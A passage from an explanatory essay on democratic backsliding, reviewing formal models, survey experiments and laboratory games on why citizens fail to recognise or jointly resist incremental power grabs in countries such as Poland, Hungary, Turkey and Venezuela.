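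But another law let parliament choose the judges who sit on the council that nominates all other judges. Until then, judges had chosen them. On its own, that law would have changed the Supreme Court slowly, as vacancies came up. Together, the laws opened a large share of the seats at once and gave the governing majority a decisive say over who filled them. CNAS's *How Poland’s Law & Justice Party Plans to Win* (2019) put the share of judges removed at 40 percent.

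Many Poles recognised what was happening, even though the combination of changes was well disguised. Tens of thousands protested in July 2017, and the president vetoed two of the three court bills before signing reworked versions that December. In October 2018 the EU's top court ordered Poland to suspend the retirement rule, and the judges went back to work, though the new council remained in place. It is harder to explain why Law and Justice won the next election anyway.

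### A committed reformer or a closet autocrat

A reform can reveal little about the intentions of the leader who passes it. In a talk covered in The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021), the political scientist Monika Nalepa pointed out that either a sincere democrat with strong views or a leader who secretly wanted unchecked power could have passed the Polish retirement law. *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) develops a formal model based on this idea.

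The leader in the model is either an ideologue or a closet autocrat. The ideologue wants a big change in policy and will use new powers only for that, whereas the closet autocrat also wants the powers for their own sake. Only the leader knows which is true. Voters see the reform the leader proposes and then decide whether to keep the leader in office.

Grillo and colleagues give a simplified version in which the reform has size r, between 0 and 1. Both kinds of leader want as much policy change as they can get, so a leader who stays in office moves policy all the way to r. Voters want a change of size b, and they lose the square of the difference between b and the change they get. They believe the leader is a closet autocrat with probability a, and if that is true, they lose a further r². If voters remove the leader, the successor leaves policy at 0, and voters lose b².

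Voters therefore keep the leader as long as

(r − b)² + a × r² ≤ b²

Multiplying out the bracket gives r² − 2br + b² + ar² ≤ b². The b² terms cancel, and dividing what remains by r leaves

r ≤ 2b / (1 + a)

This is the largest reform that voters will tolerate. (Grillo and colleagues write at one point that the limit falls as b rises, but that is a slip. The limit rises with b, which also fits their own explanation that voters who want significant change accept more extensive reforms.)

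Suppose b is 0.4. If voters think there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is a closet autocrat, the limit is 0.8 / 1.1, or about 0.73. If they think the chance is 60 percent, the limit is 0.8 / 1.6, or 0.50. A sixfold rise in suspicion therefore lowers the limit by less than a third.

An ideologue has no reason to propose less than 0.73, since they would be giving up policy for nothing, and a closet autocrat who proposed more would lose office. So both propose 0.73, and voters learn nothing from the proposal about which one they have.

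At that limit, an ideologue leaves voters about 0.05 better off than a successor would, and a closet autocrat leaves them about 0.48 worse off. If the odds are nine to one that the leader is an ideologue, the expected gain and loss balance. One time in ten, these voters will regret their choice even though they weighed the evidence correctly. This is a better argument than voter gullibility because it holds even if voters are careful and dislike authoritarian rule.

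In the simplified version, voters would tolerate some reform even if they were certain that they faced an autocrat, because they like the policy enough. In that case a is 1 and the limit is 2b / 2, which is 0.4. Uncertainty explains only the increase in the limit from 0.4 to 0.73. Voters' knowing acceptance of a reform of up to 0.4 fits poorly with Nalepa's remark that "voters would not knowingly support an autocrat".

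Chiopris and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in Poland and report clear support for the model. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment conducted around the 2019 elections to find out why Poles kept electing politicians who were eroding the rule of law, despite warnings from the European Union. People with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to re-elect a leader who made sweeping changes when they were unsure of that leader's intentions, so the effect of uncertainty depended on the voter's background.

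A bigger difficulty for this explanation is that voters learn over time. After a term or two, they have seen what the leader did with the new powers, and an ideologue would not have used them to go after rivals, so their estimate of a should rise towards 1. Hungarians who re-elected Orbán in 2014 may well have been unsure what he was after. By 2022 they had twelve years of evidence, so uncertainty explains their votes much less well, unless a compliant press had kept much of that evidence from them. Nalepa does not apply the model everywhere either, and in the same talk attributed American backsliding to a series of actions that changed what voters regard as normal.

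Emergencies can prolong the doubt. In *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, Jelnov and Senkov model a leader who imposes restrictions during a crisis. Voters and the opposition want restrictions if the crisis calls for them, but they do not know the leader's real motive. Protesting could mean opposing a measure they need, but if nobody protests and the leader is a would-be dictator, authoritarian rule begins. Although people can see the restrictions, only the government knows how badly the country needs them, so it can also make the crisis look worse than it is. In a model by Gabriele Gratton and Barton Lee, summarised by Grillo and colleagues, an authoritarian leader stays in power by censoring the news so that voters overestimate the threat.

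### Why people discount the alarm

The Polish, Hungarian and Turkish publics received many warnings. A warning from a source they trust should help voters who cannot judge a law for themselves. But the loudest warnings usually come from the opposition, which voters may distrust because it stands to gain power if they believe the warnings.

Michael Miller modelled this conflict of interest in 2021. As Grillo and colleagues describe the model, voters cannot see whether the incumbent is subverting democracy. The opposition has imperfect evidence and can call a protest. If the protest succeeds, the opposition takes office, so it has a reason to "cry wolf" when the incumbent has done nothing wrong.

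Some made-up numbers show how much damage this does. Suppose that an incumbent attempts a power grab in one year out of ten, and that the opposition raises the alarm in 80 percent of those years. If it also raises the alarm in 5 percent of the years without an attempt, an alarm is right 64 percent of the time. If it raises the alarm in half of the years without an attempt, an alarm is right only 15 percent of the time. The opposition spots real power grabs equally well in both cases, but in the second a sensible voter would stay home when it raises the alarm.

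Miller found that democracy is stable when both sides have a decent chance of winning the next election. An incumbent who is almost sure to lose can stay in office only by cheating. When the incumbent is almost sure to win, the opposition calls for protest too often, voters stop listening, and the incumbent can cheat more safely. Voters who are readier to mobilise for democracy can make matters worse, because they make false alarms more tempting to the opposition.

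Venezuela in 2004 looks much like this. The opposition was right about the Supreme Court law, but parts of the opposition had backed the 2002 coup, and it was campaigning to recall Chávez. A Venezuelan with no legal training therefore had good reason to discount what the opposition said.

Miller's assumption that voters cannot see the act fits secret ballot-rigging better than a published law. Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo's model comes closer to describing power grabs made in the open. Steimer (2026) explains it for a general audience in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. The model adds actions that do no real harm but could pass for a power grab, such as Donald Trump's wish to appear on Mount Rushmore (Luo's example). Newspapers, courts and other watchdogs decide whether to criticise, and voters suspect that some of them are simply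 hostile to the leader.

Responsible watchdogs want strong evidence before they speak so that people take their criticism seriously, but this caution can make criticism as a whole less credible. Suppose there are nine honest newspapers and one that attacks the government over everything. If the honest papers criticise the government in half of the controversies they look into, the hostile paper produces 18 percent of all criticism. If they raise their standards and criticise it in only a tenth, the hostile paper's share rises to 53 percent. Each honest criticism is now better founded, but a reader who cannot tell the papers apart has more reason to assume malice. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect.

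The model also has a good outcome. If leaders reliably lose their jobs when they are criticised, they stay out of the grey area altogether. Criticism then almost always means that something is wrong, so voters are right to act on it. Both outcomes sustain themselves, which suggests that once people in a country stop believing its watchdogs, that trust is hard to restore.

Critics with no office to gain can still be dismissed, as the Turkish Ministry of Justice's reply to the Venice Commission showed. Criticism from the leader's own side is harder to dismiss. In *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies*, Hobolt and Osnabrügge argue that politicians who criticise a member of their own party are believable because they have something to lose by doing so. In their British survey experiment, such criticism made voters less likely to choose candidates who had behaved in an authoritarian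 way.

Somer and McCoy (2026) note in *Alarm or Caution?* that defenders of democracy also often disagree about what they are seeing and how urgent it is. A voter who hears one respected figure call a law the end of democracy and another call it regrettable can reasonably accept the milder view.

### Whether official excuses work

If deception explains much of the public's passivity, a good cover story should raise support for a power grab. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested this on 5,008 people in the United States and Poland.

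In the first days of November 2024, just before the presidential election, the 3,008 Americans read a short mock news article about a state law that let an official appoint special election commissioners wherever they suspected fraud, and order new elections if they found evidence of it. Bor and Mazepus varied which party had passed the law. They also varied whether a party spokesperson declined to comment, defended the law by citing the party's electoral mandate, or defended it by accusing the other party of plotting fraud. Every version also quoted critics, including an invented non-partisan group that said the governor could now "usurp control over election results".

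The excuses had little or no effect on support. On a scale from 0 to 1, citing the mandate raised support by 0.004 and accusing the other party raised it by 0.01, but neither effect differs reliably from zero. Support was 0.10 higher when the respondent's own party had passed the law.

Many respondents had not taken in the article. Only 56 percent could say which party had passed the law, and 59 percent could identify the party's reason for it, with three options for each question. Bor and Mazepus therefore made the facts harder to miss in Poland. The 2,000 Polish respondents read about a law on political control of public broadcasting, had to answer questions about it before giving their opinion, and read it again if they got an answer wrong. Even then, only 73 percent ended up with both facts right.

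The excuses worked slightly better there. Accusing the other party raised support by 0.04, while citing the mandate had no clear effect. Among people whose favourite party had proposed the law, the accusation raised support by 0.08 and citing the mandate raised it by 0.06. Support differed by 0.20 depending on whether a favourite or a least-liked party had proposed the law, which was far larger than the effect of any excuse.

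These results are evidence against the idea that leaders talk the public into accepting power grabs. They are much weaker evidence against the closet-autocrat model. A sincere reformer and a closet autocrat would both claim to be saving democracy, so a sensible voter learns nothing from the claim and ignores it. The voter remains in doubt because either leader could have proposed the same law.

The recall figures also suggest that some people fail to recognise what is happening because they aren't paying attention. Over 40 percent of the American respondents could not say who had passed the law, even though they had read only a few short paragraphs minutes earlier. People who follow real politics in their spare time probably take in less. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because average support also stayed near the middle of the scale in Poland, where Bor and Mazepus had almost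 forced people to read the warnings.

### Whether people suspect the motive

Honorata Mazepus asked about intentions directly in an earlier survey, reported in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?* (2026). In late 2021, while Law and Justice was in power, 1,040 Poles from towns and cities read about four reforms. Three weakened checks on the government. One changed how judges are appointed, another removed the limit on presidential terms, and the third made protests harder to organise. The fourth reform moved the deadline for tax returns. Each came with a respectable reason, such as keeping protesters safe. Some respondents imagined that a party they supported was in government, some imagined a party they opposed, and the rest did not learn which party it was.

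| Reform | Average support (1 to 7) | Extra support when the respondent's own party proposed it, compared with a party they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax deadline | 4.09 | 0.43 |
| Appointment of judges | 3.48 | 0.93 |
| Presidential term limit | 2.94 | 0.67 |
| Protest registration | 2.82 | 0.55 |

Respondents were much more suspicious than the recognition view predicts. They liked all three attacks on checks and balances less than the tax reform, and on average leaned towards believing that the government wanted to weaken democracy. Even when their own party was in charge, they rated bad motives as slightly more likely than good ones across the four reforms (4.23 against 3.77 on the seven-point scale).

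The judges' reform was the most popular of the three attacks on checks and balances in the table, and party made the biggest difference to support for it. It also had perhaps the most plausible innocent explanation, since its stated aim was to remove corrupt judges. Most people can see what a president gains from removing a term limit, but their view of a change to how judges are chosen depends more on trust, which they gave mainly to their own side.

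This suggests that party loyalty partly works by changing what people think they are looking at, and that not every loyal voter sees the violation and forgives it. But a supporter who has already decided to back the reform may report good motives to justify that decision, and a survey cannot easily show whether the belief or the decision came first. Bor and Mazepus cite earlier research showing that people readily call a policy undemocratic because they dislike it.

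Mazepus's respondents were also probably more alert than the Polish public, because the sample had too many graduates and too few Law and Justice voters. More importantly, each description stated the reform's consequence plainly, for example that it would become more difficult to hold a protest, which governments rarely do. Because people judged each reform separately, the experiment could not test whether they would notice several dull laws adding up to something serious, as the Polish court laws did. The case for non-recognition is strongest for such combinations of laws, which the American and Polish experiments on excuses did not test either.

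### People who mean something else by democracy

Some voters understand a law but do not see it as an attack on democracy, because they think democracy means that the majority's choice governs. Guy Grossman and colleagues studied such people in the United States with survey experiments about a governor who improperly appoints a judge to a state's top court. According to Grillo and colleagues, these "majoritarians" did not punish even a governor from the other party, as long as a majority had elected that governor, so party loyalty cannot explain their response.

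Other evidence on majoritarian voters is mixed. Bor and Mazepus found that citing an electoral mandate hardly helped, but they also describe experiments in Britain and Spain in which a majoritarian argument raised support for weakening the courts and strengthening the executive. Kaftan and Gessler, in *The Democracy I Like*, argue that people's reactions to attacks on democracy depend on how they understand it and how satisfied they are with it. Their German and Polish respondents objected more to attacks on the liberal parts of democracy than to attacks on majority rule, the reverse of what widespread majoritarianism would produce.

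*The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* has perhaps the most direct evidence that these beliefs affect votes. In this Polish experiment, people chose between invented candidates with different views on democracy. Those more strongly attached to liberal democracy, which includes limits on what a majority may do, were more likely to reject candidates who opposed it, even candidates from their own party.

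Better information about a law would do little to change a majoritarian's mind. Someone who thinks parliament should pick the judges' council will not be alarmed to learn that it now does.

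## The view that people recognise it but cannot act together

Another explanation for why open power grabs succeed is that each person would resist if enough others did, but doubts that enough others will, so hardly anyone acts. These people may know well what they stand to lose. The Poles in Mazepus's survey tended to suspect the government's motives even when their own party was in power, and nearly half of Turkish voters voted against the executive presidency in 2017. In terms of the earlier test, V is high but p is low, and telling people more about what the government has done does not change p.

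### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) set out the standard model of this idea, a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups, take from one, or take from both. Both groups see the ruler's choice. Each then decides whether to challenge it or put up with it, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join in, and a group that challenges loses something whether or not the challenge succeeds.

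The payoffs below come from a version that Cason and Mui (2012) built for an experiment in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. When the ruler takes from a group, that group loses 6 but the ruler gains only 3, because half is destroyed in the seizure. A ruler who takes from just one group gives 1 of those 3 to the other group. Challenging the ruler reduces a group's payoff by 1. Each cell lists the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

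| Ruler's move | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, favours B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, favours A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

The ruler gains most by taking from both groups, but this is risky. A group that challenges gets 7 if the other group joins and 1 if it doesn't, compared with 2 for doing nothing, so it should challenge whenever it thinks the chance of the other joining is above one in six.

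The ruler is much safer taking from A alone. B gets 9 by doing nothing, 8 by challenging alone and 7 by challenging together with A, so B does nothing whatever A does. A can predict this, and since a lone challenge would only turn its 2 into a 1, A also does nothing. Both groups have seen everything and neither has made a mistake, yet the ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6, and the three of them together have 19 instead of 22.

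If they play the game only once and everyone cares only about their own payoff, there is no equilibrium in which the ruler respects both groups.

### What an agreed limit changes

The two groups can resist together if the players expect to meet again. In Weingast's solution, as Cason and Mui describe it, both groups challenge any abuse, whoever the victim is, as long as both have always done so before. If either group fails to challenge an abuse, the ruler takes from both groups in every later round and nobody resists.

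Suppose the ruler takes from A and offers B a share. If B challenges, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. If B accepts, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. By challenging, B gives up 2 now to gain 6 in every later round. If B values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, the later gains are worth 6d / (1 − d), which is more than 2 whenever d is above 1/4. With d at 0.9, challenging is worth 79 to B and accepting is worth 27. Because the ruler would get nothing if both groups challenged, the ruler leaves them alone, and neither has to challenge.

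No court or police force stands above the ruler in this game. The limit holds because each group expects the other to defend it, which requires them to agree in advance on what counts as an abuse. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) put this agreement at the centre of their theory of law in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. When ordinary people have to do the punishing, they need a shared standard of what is punishable, and it has to be clear, stable, open and general. A written constitution can supply that standard. It cannot enforce itself, but A and B can each use it to judge when the other will act.

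Weingast's historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the strongholds of one party, the Whigs, by rewriting town charters. The rival Tories helped him and gained from it. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading figures from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things a monarch may not do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Countries may often agree on such limits only after a ruler has attacked both sides, which does little to protect those attacked first.

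The same repeated game, with the same payoffs, also has an equilibrium in which the ruler takes from A forever and B accepts a share. The model therefore fits a free country and a tyranny equally well, and cannot explain on its own which one a country becomes.

### Why an election date matters

In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) asked why, if fear of revolt can make a ruler hold elections, it can't also make the ruler govern well without them.

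Fearon's answer is that people don't know enough about each other. In the model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens and keeps the rest. Each citizen who protests loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough of them protest. If everyone can see what everyone else received, the citizens can sustain a pact much like Weingast's. But real citizens mostly see their own taxes, job and children's school. Someone who has done badly can't tell whether the ruler has cheated thousands of people or only them. Fearon proves that if small protests go unnoticed, the citizens get nothing in any peaceful equilibrium.

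Elections help citizens act together in two ways. The count turns many private grievances into one public number. And because everyone knows when the next election is due, a ruler who cancels it gives the whole country the same signal on the same day. Citizens don't need to follow what the ruler does with the budget, as long as they are ready to protest if the vote doesn't happen or the loser won't leave.

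Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) extend this argument in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*. In their model, an election is only a noisy public measure of the incumbent's popularity, and the rule that losers leave office is a convention about when to protest. Incumbents who fall below 50 percent leave quietly because they expect mass protests if they stay. The convention can survive only if election results are informative and citizens are not too polarised. In a very polarised country, people decide whether to protest largely on their feelings about the leader, whatever the result. Leaders there can still fall, but it may take actual protests. Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia both fell after protests against fraudulent elections.

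This would explain why Orbán, Chávez and Erdoğan all kept holding elections while changing the conditions under which they were held. Redrawn districts or a less critical press make it harder for the opposition to win, but neither gives citizens an obvious moment to revolt together.

### People who hide what they think

In Weingast's game, each group knows what the other wants. The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people hide what they want. In 1987 he coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing, under social pressure, a view one does not hold. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran stressed that people dislike doing this and lose something by it, so a regime that looks popular may depend on many people who would be glad to stop pretending.

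The twenty households from the earlier example show how much this can hide. Suppose that one household will sign a petition against the chair regardless of who else does. A second will sign once two others have, and so will a third. The fourth needs to see three signatures, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the twentieth, which needs nineteen. The first household signs and nobody follows, so the chair appears to have only one opponent. Now suppose that, after a bad week, the second household becomes willing to sign after just one other. It signs, then the third does, then the fourth, and eventually all twenty have signed. Nobody, including the residents, could have predicted that one household's private change of mood would have this effect. Kuran explained the collapse of the East European communist governments in 1989 in much the same way.

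Kuran's account probably matters less where the ruler is elected. Hungarians could vote in secret and read independent opinion polls, so they had a fair idea of how many others opposed Orbán. But people deciding whether to act need to know how many opponents would take risks, and polls don't show this because answering a pollster involves little risk. A teacher or civil servant who could lose their job has good reason to keep their willingness to act private.

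*Political salience and regime resilience* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys, 2025) updates Kuran's kind of model. People in it want to act on their convictions, but they also want to be on the winning side, because the winners punish the losers. Suppose the government would punish failed rebels three times as harshly as victorious rebels would punish its defenders. Someone with no strong feelings then joins a revolt only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. Convinced opponents of the government join at a lower chance of success, while its convinced supporters require a higher one and may never join.

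The effect of growing public interest in politics depends on how heavily failed rebels are punished. When punishments are light, a rise in interest from a low level makes the regime more fragile, because hidden opponents start acting on their views and a smaller shock is enough to set off a wider revolt. When punishments are heavy, the same rise can make the regime safer, because supporters who might otherwise have joined a winning revolt to protect themselves become more willing to stand by the regime. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and colleagues mainly have in mind a democracy under attack from a would-be autocrat, so in their model people who like democracy can also go over to the autocrat because they expect the autocrat to win.

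### Ten small steps

In the earlier five-step example, people who weighed each step by itself never resisted, while people who looked ahead had good reason to resist early. The same holds if a ruler takes power in ten steps that each do a citizen 1 unit of harm, and joining a revolt does 3 units. Revolting is not worthwhile to prevent a single step, but it is worthwhile to prevent all ten, which together do 10 units of harm.

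A citizen who adds the steps up will find a revolt over the first one worth joining if its chance of success is above 30 percent. By the seventh step the chance has to be above 75 percent, and from the eighth on joining is no longer worthwhile, because at most 3 remains to be saved.

So there are seven steps at which a sensible, far-sighted citizen might make a stand, and that is a problem in itself. Suppose that 100 citizens have all done this sum and that a revolt needs 40 of them. If they have never discussed where to stand, their choices may spread evenly over the seven steps, about 14 people to each. Fourteen people come out over the first step, fail, pay their 3 and go home. Another 14 come out over the second. By the seventh step all 100 have resisted, every one of them for good reasons, and there were never more than about 14 in the street. (If the early ones could hold out, there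 would be over 40 by the third step, which is one reason why protest camps worry governments more than marches do.)

A bright line solves this by picking one of the seven steps. It is a clear rule whose breach everyone treats as the signal to resist. If the citizens have agreed that the line is the first step, nobody needs to ask whether preventing a loss of 1 is worth giving up 3 when the ruler takes it. Because everyone has been waiting for the same event, p is high. Citizens know that the others will resist now and may not act together again, so they must choose between resisting today and losing all 10.

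The line at which people agree to resist has to be easy to see and hard to argue about, but it doesn't have to fall on the most harmful step. A presidential term limit works well because anyone can tell when a president has broken it, whereas people can disagree about what violates "judicial independence". Polish respondents in Mazepus's study disliked the removal of a term limit more than a change in how judges are appointed, and their view of the removal depended less on which party was responsible. South Korea's resistance to martial law in 2024 shows how fast people can act once a leader crosses a line that everyone recognises.

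But incumbents can also see the bright lines. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, quotes Fearon's later observation that elected rulers commonly undermine democracy in steps each "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". They pad the vote in a few places, or accuse one opposition figure of a crime. A bright line may therefore protect what it covers, such as the holding of elections, while the incumbent takes nearly everything that can be taken without crossing it.

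### Why a large crowd is harder than two groups

Neither of Weingast's two groups can leave the work to the other, because a challenge fails unless both take part. But in a crowd of 100 where 40 people are enough for a challenge to succeed, each person would rather be among the 60 who stay home and benefit anyway. Agreeing on a bright line does not remove this free-rider problem.

Suppose that each of the other 99 citizens will turn out with probability 0.4. The chance that exactly 39 of them come, so that one more person tips the balance, is about 8 percent. With 10 at stake, a purely selfish citizen can expect to gain 0.8 by joining but lose 3. With a million citizens and the same proportions, the chance of tipping the balance is below one in a thousand.

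Fearon deals with this by supposing that citizens have a collective reputation to protect. If anyone shirks, everyone stops believing in the pact, and the ruler takes everything from then on. But he also questions whether anyone in a very large population would notice one person staying at home. The assumption is more plausible if the "citizens" are organised groups, such as unions or churches, that have already solved the problem of shirking among their own members. But a few strong groups may protect only themselves. Fearon's model also has equilibria in which the groups able to remove the ruler do well and everyone else gets nothing, which he compares to dictatorships that rest on the army and large landowners.

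The risk to each protester also tends to fall as the crowd grows. Little and colleagues mention a report that snipers in Syria had orders to shoot ten people at each protest. Each person's chance of being shot would then be one in a hundred in a crowd of 1,000, and one in ten thousand in a crowd of 100,000. In a much milder case, Hungary's parliament changed the law in March 2025 so that police could ban the Budapest Pride march and fine people for going, using facial-recognition software to identify them. Well over 100,000 people went in June, many more than in any earlier year, and the police later announced that they would not fine them.

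Some people protest because they want to. Fearon notes that a protest can be fun once it is big enough to be safe, and gives Ukraine's Orange Revolution as an example. Little and colleagues include a reward for protesting against a disliked leader in their model. That seems realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any turnout can be explained by assuming some amount of enjoyment.

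### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had 522 students in Australia and the United States play Weingast's game for money, using the payoffs in the table above. One player in each group of three was the leader throughout, and the other two were citizens. The instructions avoided words like "ruler" and "abuse". The leader, called Person 1, chose one of four "earnings squares", and the citizens, Persons 2 and 3, then each chose X or Y. After every round all three saw what everybody had done and earned, so nobody could hide anything or dispute what had happened.

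Some players met new partners every round, which comes close to playing the game once. Others stayed together for 8 rounds, for 50 rounds, or until a die roll ended the match. In half of the main treatments, after seeing the leader's move each round, the two citizens could also send each other one message to signal whether they intended to resist. The leader knew about these messages but could not read them.

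The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning. Joint resistance is the share of divide-and-rule abuses that both citizens challenged.

| Partners | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages | Rounds with abuse, no messages | Rounds with abuse, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
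| Same until a die roll ended the match (8 rounds on average) | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

If the players had cared only about money, those with new partners every round should never have resisted together, so the 7 percent is more than the simple theory predicts. Some people will evidently give up earnings to stop an abuse that benefits them, but there were few of them, and leaders exploited this. Early on, quite a few leaders tried taking from both citizens and met joint resistance 69 percent of the time. They quickly learned to target one citizen instead, and after the first ten rounds more than 95 percent of abuses had a single victim.

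Repetition, on which Weingast's solution depends, did surprisingly little by itself. It also let leaders retaliate. When the favoured citizen sided with the victim, the leader often made that citizen the next victim. In the eight-round matches where abuse persisted, nine leaders faced first-round resistance from the favoured citizen alone, and eight of them then targeted that citizen.

Cason and Mui tested whether this threat kept people quiet by running a version in which the citizens swapped labels at random each round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, although the citizens exchanged no messages, and resistance by favoured citizens rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent. This result helps to explain why Turkish MPs held up their ballot papers before the cameras in 2017. A leader who can see who defects can punish them, and supporters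 who show their votes cast suspicion on everyone who doesn't.

The messages worked, but their effect depended on who sent them. When only the victim signalled an intention to resist, joint resistance followed in at most 4 percent of cases, compared with 48 to 70 percent when both citizens did. Victims always have a reason to call for resistance, so the other side learns little from their call. It learns more when the favoured citizen signals an intention to resist. Hobolt and Osnabrügge's finding about critics from the leader's own party fits this well.

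Richer conversation helped far more. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let the citizens write freely to each other, and successful joint resistance rose to 58 percent, from 15 percent among players who could send only restricted messages. Players with new partners and no messages had managed 7 percent. The freedom to write anything mattered more than having several chances to signal an intention. Even with free conversation, about four in ten abuses succeeded.

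Case studies of real countries can't rule out that people failed to resist because they hadn't understood the abuse. These experiments can, because everyone in the laboratory saw the abuse, knew exactly what it cost, and could have stopped it. Yet in the main games without messages, only 7 to 14 percent of divide-and-rule abuses met joint resistance after the first 20 rounds. Seeing an abuse is therefore not enough to make people resist it together. Because Cason and Mui changed one thing at a time, their results also show that talking to each other and hiding from the leader both cause more resistance.

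The percentages themselves don't carry over to countries. Resistance required both students to act, so neither could free-ride, and two people can reach an understanding much more easily than two million. Resisting cost them a fraction of a dollar, and no leader could read their messages or jail them. These differences should make resistance harder in a country. But countries also have parties, unions and newspapers that organise people, and citizens may care more about their constitution than about a few experimental francs. Using individuals as players is less of a problem than it might seem. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, every player was a group making a joint decision, and the rates of abuse and resistance were the same as for individuals.

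### What protesters do when they learn about each other

The coordination account predicts that people will become more likely to protest when they learn that more of their neighbours plan to, but the best-known field experiment found the reverse. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked students at a Hong Kong university how many fellow students they expected at the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. The day before the march, the researchers told a random subset how many actually planned to go. Students became less likely to attend if they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that it would be lower. They behaved like free riders, or like people who felt more needed when fewer others were coming.

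That is a serious result against the theory, but it comes from the 1 July march, an annual, legal event that carried little personal risk at the time, and no particular turnout was going to bring the government down. People deciding whether to defy a ban may well reason differently, because their safety depends on how many others join them.

Other field evidence is mixed. Anselm Hager and colleagues, in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), gave supporters high or low official estimates of turnout before a right-wing and a left-wing demonstration in Germany. A larger expected crowd on their own side made left-wing supporters keener to go and right-wing supporters less keen. Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger social motives on the left. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), returned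 to Hong Kong and paid some students to attend the 2017 march. Those students were more likely to march again a year later, but only if enough of the people around them had also been paid. This result is closer to Fearon's point about organised groups than to the picture of isolated citizens estimating national turnout.

### Where the account runs into trouble

Opponents often act together and still lose. Four days after Turkish police detained İmamoğlu in March 2025, the CHP opened its presidential primary to the whole country and reported about 15 million votes. This was a very strong public signal of opposition, yet he stayed in prison. Venezuela's opposition protested for four months in 2017, and in 2024 it published tally sheets showing that it had won the presidency. That was about as clear a violation as an election can produce, but Maduro began his new term anyway. In these cases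 p did not hold people back for long, if at all. They turned out in great numbers but could not overcome a government that already controlled the courts and the police.

This limits the coordination account to the earlier steps, when a crowd could still have changed the outcome. In Poland in July 2017, for example, less than two years after Law and Justice took office, tens of thousands of protesters were enough to help bring about two vetoes.

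A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about where the limits are, and a pact to defend each other's rights is of little use if the parties can't agree on what those rights are. Even the United States, usually the model of a constitution that its citizens uphold, had no agreed limit on slavery, the question that divided it most. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which kept producing crises.

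Ingham argues that such disputes also do lasting damage. In 2016, for example, the US Senate refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. No written rule required hearings, and it was debatable whether an unwritten one did, since Senate Democrats had earlier stalled nominees to lower courts. Citizens sincerely disagreed about whether the refusal was legitimate. But someone who thought it was an abuse, and saw that millions of others weren't bothered, could easily conclude that those people didn't care about the rules and so expect less help in opposing the next abuse.

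A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 70 percent of citizens would defend the rules if others did, and the other 30 percent back the incumbent regardless. The incumbent makes a legally doubtful move that half of the defenders sincerely consider lawful, so 65 percent of citizens accept it. An observer who thinks the move was plainly illegal might assume that only one defender in ten could have misread it. To explain the 65 percent, the observer has to conclude that about 61 percent of citizens are blind partisans and only 39 percent are defenders. As a result, p falls sharply, even though nobody's commitment to democracy has changed.

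The mechanism depends on people thinking the rules are clearer than they are, which seems a safe enough assumption about most political arguments. If observers expected honest citizens to split evenly over the move, an even split would not discourage them. Ingham concludes that would-be autocrats have a reason to seek out moves of doubtful legality, even ones that gain them little directly, because the disagreement weakens resistance to whatever comes next.

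Weingast's solution also assumes that the favoured group, B, expects to be the next victim if the pact breaks, which is why it defends A. If B is confident of staying in favour, accepting the ruler's offer brings it 9 in every round, while challenging brings 7 now and 8 afterwards, so B accepts however much it cares about the future. A rural Fidesz voter in 2014 had no obvious reason to think that Orbán would turn on people like them. Warning such voters that they will be next may be good strategy for an opposition, but the warning is often false.

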